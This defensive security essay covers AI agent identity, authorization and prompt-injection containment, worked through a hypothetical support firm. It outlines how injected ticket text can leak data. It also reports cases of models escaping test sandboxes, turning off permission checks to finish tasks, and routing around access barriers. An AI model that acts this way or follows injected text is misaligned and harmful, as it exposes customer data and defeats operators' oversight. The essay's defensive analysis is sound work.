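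In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper addresses the question of how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision. It also proposes a demonstration project to adapt existing identity systems to these agents. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November, when the project was still being planned.

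Meanwhile, NIST staff began a series of blog posts. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need a strong foundation in identity. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for the systems that would manage those identities.

The IETF draft is more detailed. Its authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, and they chose to combine existing standards instead of writing new ones. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software, and ask for the following:

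- Each agent has exactly one identifier and can prove with a cryptographic key that the identifier is its own.
- Agents receive short-lived credentials while they run. The draft calls fixed API keys an "antipattern", because they identify nobody and are hard to replace.
- Logs record the agent, the user it acted for, the tool, the action and the decision, so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened.
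- A click on "approve" in a chat window does not count as authorization by itself. The authorization server has to turn it into a grant, for instance by sending a request to the user's phone.

The last requirement would help against an attack through a model gateway, because an attacker who controls the assistant's software can skip a dialog inside it but can't produce a grant that only the authorization server issues.

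The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and in September replaced it with a successor under the group's own name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), a July draft from Alibaba, covers chains of delegation, in which one agent passes work to another, and evidence that the user consented. A company designing an integration now has to build on OAuth as it stands and expect the agent specifications built on top of it to change.

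### What companies do at present

Practice seems to be well behind the drafts. Token Security found that 51% of the external actions of "agentic chatbots" use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth, The Hacker News reports. It also found that 65% of those agents had never been used since they were created.

These figures come from a vendor that sells a remedy. The 51% counts actions, so a few busy chatbots could account for much of it, and it doesn't measure how much the credentials permit. A hard-coded key that can only read a price list, for example, is harmless. Still, the figure is consistent with the official tool servers that start from one stored credential. The figure for unused agents may be more useful, because a company can delete those agents and their credentials without making anyone's work harder.

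Employees also bring their own agents. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) lists how these get into work systems. Some ask for OAuth consent, and the employee clicks "Allow". Others sign in through a browser with the employee's saved password, or use a long-lived key the employee created for them. Only the OAuth route leaves an entry in the list of authorised applications, the list that would have revealed the AI office product behind the Vercel break-in. An agent that logs in with a password looks like the employee, and the company can't give it a separate identity because it doesn't know the agent is there.

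### When the employee has too much access already

Delegated access is only as narrow as the employee's own permissions, and people collect permissions as they change roles. Suppose the support employee at Pellworth came from the finance department two years ago and nobody removed her old permissions. She can read 60,000 records, and so can an assistant that acts with her permissions.

This access mattered less before the assistant arrived, because she had no reason to open those records and a thief would have needed her login. An assistant can search all 60,000 in one call, and text in a stranger's ticket might make it do so. Central control doesn't help by itself. MCP's extension for companies assigns access according to users' existing groups and roles, so any mistakes in those carry over to the assistant.

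The objection is therefore a good one against relying on delegated access alone, but it is weaker against using the intersection. If *U* contains 60,000 records and *T* contains one, the assistant still gets one. A mistake in the employee's permissions does harm only if the task grant has the same mistake. Pellworth should remove the old finance rights anyway, because anyone who steals her password could also use them.

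### Setup costs and consent fatigue

Narrow grants take work, much of it for people who are trying to do something else. If Pellworth had 30 support employees and moved all four connectors to delegated access, each employee would have to approve four connections before answering tickets, or 120 in total. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* calls authorization and repeated consent prompts one of the biggest pain points for companies, and says that the friction leads people to use brittle workarounds. Requesting every permission at once doesn't solve this, because users also decline dialogs with long lists of permissions.

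The extension replaces those approvals with one login. mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026) describes the exchange behind it.

1. The employee logs in to the AI application through the company's identity provider.
2. The provider checks the company's policy and issues a signed statement about the employee, using token exchange.
3. The application presents that statement to the tool server's authorization server and receives an ordinary access token.

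Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic has built it into Claude. Companies such as Atlassian and Supabase support it in their tool servers.

This removes 120 approvals and gives security staff one place to see and withdraw access. However, the application connects every permitted server at the first login, including those the employee will never use, and each one adds to what an attacker can reach through that employee's sessions. An administrator can limit this by assigning servers to small groups. The extension also does not change the third factor in the intersection, because it controls which servers an employee may use but does not account for which customer today's ticket concerns.

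Task grants need not produce more prompts. If software derives the grant from the ticket, the employee sees an approval request only when the assistant needs something outside that ticket. Servers face a similar tradeoff between interruptions and broader tokens when they ask for further scopes, and no setting avoids both. Model Context Protocol recommends that they include related scopes that people commonly need together, which reduces interruptions but makes tokens somewhat broader.

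Pellworth can rebuild its four connectors in stages. The SQL database should come first, because its shared login can read the courier firm's key, and removing that login's access to the settings table requires no new tokens or consent screens. Customer records are a good place to try task grants, since nearly every ticket concerns one customer. The mail connector already has delegated access and mostly needs a smaller scope that permits searching but not sending or deleting. The ticket connector can keep its service account the longest, provided somebody first goes through the old tickets and replaces the keys people left in them.

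## Access control, 2023 to 2026: limiting what injected text can set in motion

Suppose Pellworth has moved its assistant to task grants. While an employee works on a ticket, the assistant can read one customer's record and post replies to that ticket, which is the access the job needs. A stranger who files the ticket in the customer's name can still include text that makes the assistant copy the staff's private notes into the reply, or promise a refund that nobody approved. Either reply passes every permission check, because a permission specifies only an action and a record. It can't let the assistant read the notes for an employee while forbidding it to repeat them to a customer.

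Companies can try to stop the model from following injected text, or they can assume that it sometimes will and limit what it can do as a result. Expert advice moved towards the second approach between 2023 and 2025. Injection success rates have since fallen a long way, which raises the question of whether the limits are still worthwhile.

### From filtering to containment

Willison questioned filters as a defense within days of naming prompt injection, and in April 2023 he proposed splitting the work between two models. Only a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, and a separate, privileged model calls the tools. Meanwhile, developers trained models to rank their instructions above anything in the data, and Microsoft found that marking the untrusted parts of a prompt made injection harder.

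In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences of this kind with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero in their own tests.

In December 2025, David C urged companies to treat the remaining risk as permanent. Because a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, no product or appliance can remove the problem, and he advises companies to be wary of any that claims to "stop" it. He still recommends marking untrusted text, but gives priority to limits in ordinary software. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults, and he expects a similar wave of break-ins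 if companies put models into most of their applications without planning for injection.

He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. At Pellworth anyone can fill in the web form, so an assistant that had read a ticket would keep only an anonymous visitor's access and couldn't tell the employee whether the customer had paid. If customers had to log in first, the assistant could keep that customer's access, and injected text could reach only what its author was already allowed to see. The staff notes would be safe, but the employee would have to look them up by hand.

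### What a 1% success rate means over 100 attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
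|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who sends the same text 100 times may fail each time for the same reason, so the formula's figure is too high. The figure is too low for an attacker who learns from each failure.

Automation also reduces the effort each attack attempt takes. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. It succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses before release, but an attacker with enough computing power could train something similar.

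A company can lower *n* as well as *p*. Pellworth could limit how many tickets one sender may file in a day, and stop the assistant from reading further tickets from a sender whose text has led to refused tool calls. These measures do little against an attacker with thousands of addresses, though they leave more traces for staff to find.

### Injection rates in late 2026

For each major model, AI developers publish a system card that describes the model's tests and known risks. The 2026 cards include several kinds of injection rate.

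| Model | Test | What the figure counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's public contest, safeguards on | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Rate as reported | 2.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | Rate with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

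The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The attacks in the second row tried to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money while the model was coding, calling tools or operating a computer. They come from a contest run by the testing company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the contest in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 27.0% on the same attacks.

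*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% against direct attacks, compared with 97.13% against indirect ones. The indirect score matters more for an assistant that reads strangers' tickets, and it is well below Astra's. A company that switches its assistant to another model in the same family may therefore change how often injections succeed, even if it changes nothing else.

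The 0.41% figure for Claude comes from a summary by Digital Applied (2026), which gives 2.09% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. This rate could mean two things. If 0.41% of single attempts succeed, 200 independent attempts have a 56% chance of at least one success. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts worked, the result is far stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 had the best result of any of the company's models on an external injection benchmark.

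Google's results are hard to compare with these. In a comparison from the time of GPT-5.2, VentureBeat listed Google as publishing only relative improvements, which show that one model does better than another but not how often attacks succeed. A company that builds on Google's Gemini models therefore can't use these figures in the formula for repeated attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied widely between tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's automated indirect attacks succeeded against it 3.77% of the time, but cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a real breach. In the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate over 15 attempts was 27.0%. In a third test, OpenAI put improper instructions on a simulated message board, in a setting it had repeatedly revised to bring out bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol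 followed the instructions in 52% of samples, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Models have become better at resisting injection. In 2025 the best attacks that Zhang and colleagues measured succeeded about three times in four, and OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them too easily. A success rate of 0.21% is low enough to protect Pellworth from most people who try once out of curiosity, but it does not rule out success by someone who can file tickets for weeks or who has found a kind of attack that the tests left out.

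### Three conditions for theft, and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out covers only theft. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, however persuasive the text, but an assistant that can delete records or pay invoices can do harm without sending anything to the attacker. In October 2025 Meta published a broader version, the "Agents Rule of Two". Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected text, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

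- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without a person approving its actions or another reliable check validating them. The agent can also start a new session with an empty context, which leaves the untrusted text behind. Meta also permits a one-way switch, in which an agent browses the web first and then loses its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

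Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the pair A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do damage if a stranger's text can make it change things. Meta then relabelled the pairs as lower risk. The rule is therefore more useful as a quick test for the worst combinations than as proof that a design is sound. Either rule would have flagged the GitHub and Supabase set-ups of 2025 before anyone attacked them.

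### The Rule of Two at Pellworth

When an employee asks Pellworth's assistant about a ticket, the session has all three properties. The ticket is untrusted, the invoices are private, and the assistant can post a reply the customer will see.

Pellworth could remove C by having the assistant write a draft that only the employee can post. It would also have to stop the chat window from loading outside images or showing links from the model's answers, because either can carry data out. Together, these changes would close the automatic path from a stranger's ticket to another customer's invoice and back to the stranger. Injected text could still put the wrong invoice into the draft, but the data would stay inside the company unless the employee posted the draft without reading it.

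The change makes overnight replies harder. If customers who ask at two in the morning when their engineer is coming now get an answer overnight, they would have to wait until someone arrives at work. Pellworth could partly restore that service with a separate session that reads the ticket, has no access to private data and can post only one of a few fixed messages. The session could tell a customer how to check an appointment but could not look it up.

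Removing A instead would make the assistant useless for tickets, and removing B would stop it from answering questions about invoices. C is the easiest property to give up here because an employee is usually present. The choice would be harder for a company with no employee present.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

The Rule of Two removes a capability from the whole session. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a design that keeps all the tools available but controls which data may reach each one.

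CaMeL builds on Willison's pair of models. His version had a gap: injected text could not add a tool call, but it could change a value that a legitimate call used. If a user asks an assistant to send a document to the address in some meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address. CaMeL therefore tracks values as well as steps. At Pellworth, it would handle the question of whether a customer has paid like this:

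1. The privileged model reads the employee's question and the list of tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, finds the invoice number in it, looks up the invoice and reports its status.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The order of the steps is now fixed.
3. When the program needs a value from free text, it gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns the value in a set format and can't call tools.
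4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from two others inherits the restrictions of both.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. The policy for posting a reply might require that the customer who filed the ticket is allowed to read everything in it.
6. If the policy forbids the call, the interpreter blocks it or asks the employee.

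Injected text can make the quarantined model return the wrong invoice number, and the employee may then see the wrong invoice. The injected text cannot add a step that posts the invoice, because the privileged model wrote the program before the ticket was fetched. If the program already includes a reply, the labels should keep another customer's invoice out of it.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, about 8% fewer tasks than an undefended system, which completed 84%. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

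The "provable" guarantee covers a specific set of attacks and depends on somebody writing correct policies for each tool. It does not cover text that merely misleads the reader, such as a planted recommendation in a hotel review. An attacker can sometimes learn a private value indirectly, for example by counting how often a program fetches an outside page. The guarantee also does not apply to someone with a stolen token, who never goes through the interpreter.

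CaMeL works least well when the plan itself depends on untrusted data. A request such as "Do what this email asks" gives the privileged model nothing to plan from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on CaMeL, describe simpler designs for simpler tasks. In one, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Pellworth could use this design to sort tickets.

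*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such agents normally look at the screen before deciding each step, but here the planner has to write out possible branches in advance. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test, a much larger loss than on AgentDojo. An attacker could still change what was on the screen to steer the agent into a branch the planner had written for a different situation. Google released the original CaMeL as research code, not a supported product, so companies that want its guarantees have to do much of the engineering themselves.

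### Controls around the assistant

Most companies will combine a design rule with controls outside the model. These six differ in which route into the company they affect.

| Control | Injected text | Stolen token | Server takeover or request forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Stops a bad call if the person notices it | No effect | Little effect, because an intruder can skip the dialog |
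| Limits on outgoing connections | Stop data from going straight to the attacker's server | No effect | Stop requests to blocked destinations |
| Isolated tool servers | No effect on paths through the model | Fewer tokens in one place | Keep one takeover from exposing every credential |
| Tool-call logs | Can reveal the attack | Reveal it only when compared with the other service's log | Can reveal it if stored on another machine |
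| Decoy tools and credentials | Can reveal the attack | Can reveal a search for credentials | Can reveal a search for credentials |
| Emergency revocation | Removes the access, but leaves the text | Stops the token | Stops copied credentials, but leaves the intruder |

### Human approval

Human approval works best for rare actions with visible consequences. The approval dialog should show the recipient and the exact text or record, taken directly from the proposed tool call, because injected text can influence a summary written by the model.

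OpenAI tested a policy that tells the model when to pause and ask, for example before a purchase. In simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but it leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%). The tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions instead of injected text, so they show that asking reduces ordinary mistakes but provide little evidence about attackers, who could try to persuade the model not to ask.

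Software outside the model therefore has to enforce the pause. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks or starting helper agents with the checks turned off, apparently to finish the user's task. No attacker was involved, but if the model can turn off a check, injected text could get it to do so.

The people who approve tool calls are the other weak point. If 30 Pellworth employees each handled 40 tickets a day and approved one call per ticket, they would approve 1,200 calls a day, nearly all of them harmless. Invariant Labs observed that many users simply allow every call. Neither its report nor OpenAI's test measures how often a busy employee catches a bad call, which is what a designer would most like to know.

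Some products now ask users for approval less often. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has used an automatic check instead of approval prompts by default since mid-August 2026. It also reports that a commissioned test found no successful injections, but that Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. An automatic check avoids the fatigue that repeated prompts cause in users, but an attacker who finds a way past it can use the same method again.

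### Limits on outgoing connections

Pellworth could allow its tool servers to connect only to the four systems they need, and block the chat window from loading anything from outside. This would stop data from leaving in an image address and make a forged request to the cloud metadata service fail. The connection rule has to cover internal destinations too, and the software must check the final address after any redirect, which Copilot Studio did not do in 2024.

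Data can still leave through an approved destination. EchoLeak used a Microsoft service that was on the approved list, and an attacker could use Pellworth's ticket system, which has to stay reachable. Limits on destinations work best with a rule about which data may go into a reply.

Limits on outgoing connections don't prevent the use of a stolen token, because the thief connects from somewhere else. The service that holds the data can block the thief by limiting incoming connections. Okta reported after the Drift thefts that someone had tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed, because the account accepted connections only from known addresses. This is one of the few cases in which a company could identify the control that stopped a real attack. Limits on incoming connections are harder to apply when a vendor's product connects from changing addresses.

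### Isolating tool servers

Pellworth runs all four tool servers on one machine with one configuration file. If it gave each server its own container and its own credential, an intruder who took over the ticket server would no longer find the database login beside it. For this to help, Pellworth would also have to close the network paths between the containers. Isolation would not stop injected text from moving from tickets to invoices through the model, which is connected to both servers by design.

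Containers and other sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases, found in a review of the company's own records, in which a Claude model had reached the internet during tests in other companies' environments and got into the real systems of three organisations. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have reached, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

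Although these models were doing security tests and Pellworth's assistant answers questions about heat pumps, the incidents matter to Pellworth because an intruder with a capable model could look for the same kinds of flaw. It is safer to assume that a container will only slow an intruder down, and to keep valuable credentials off the machine.

### Logs and decoys

Logs can shorten an attack, though they can't stop a call. David C recommends logging prompts and tool calls, and says a company should know in advance what normal use looks like. Pellworth could start with the rule that a session opened for one customer's ticket should not include requests for another customer's invoice.

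Failed calls are a useful sign of an attacker experimenting, but models also cause them during legitimate tasks. When OpenAI placed barriers such as access errors in front of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. An alert on every refused call would make staff investigate many harmless cases. Refused calls that all follow text from one sender are a better signal.

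OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so investigators should rely on the record of what the software ran and treat the model's explanation as a lead to check.

Someone who uses a stolen mail token bypasses the assistant and leaves nothing in its log, but the mail service still records the request. If Pellworth compared the two logs each day, a mail search with no matching tool call would suggest that somebody else had the token. The comparison works only if the company keeps both logs and their clocks agree.

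Decoys give a clearer signal because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. Pellworth could place a false cloud key in the configuration file and another in an old ticket, and have the provider send an alert if anyone tried either. A decoy tool, such as one that appears to export every customer record, could catch injected text that tells the model to look for data. Credentials make better decoys than tools, though, because the model might call a decoy tool by mistake, and the tool's description takes up space in every prompt.

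Evidence for decoys comes mostly from servers that researchers left open on the internet. On one of them, most active intruders looked for credentials, and attackers later tried some of the credentials they had stolen. That supports planting fake credentials where intruders will look. But a company can't infer from this how quickly its own staff would notice the alert, or how often an attacker would recognise the bait.

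### Revocation during an incident

Of the six controls, only revocation can stop a stolen token outright. Pellworth has to revoke the token at the service that accepts it, because deleting it from the assistant's configuration leaves the thief's copy working. Stolen copies also kept working after Context.ai shut down its cloud environment. Pellworth therefore needs to list in advance every credential, the service that accepts it and the person who can revoke it at night.

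The order also matters:

1. Disconnect the assistant and its tool servers, so that no further calls go out. Keep a copy of the logs and of the affected machine.
2. Revoke the refresh tokens as well as the access tokens, and end open sessions.
3. Rebuild any server the attacker controlled before giving it new credentials, which altered software could otherwise copy to the attacker, as in the RAGFlow case.
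4. Replace every credential in the data that the attacker could read, including keys pasted into tickets.
5. Reconnect one system at a time, starting with read-only access.

Pellworth can practise the first two steps on a quiet morning and time them. The drill should cover every connected service, since the attacker who stole Drift's tokens used them to access email as well as Salesforce.

If the attack began with text injected into a ticket, replacing the credentials will not end it. The ticket is still in the queue, and the next employee who asks for a summary will feed the same text to a model that has access again. Before reconnecting the assistant, someone has to find the ticket and any copies in the document store or the assistant's saved notes.
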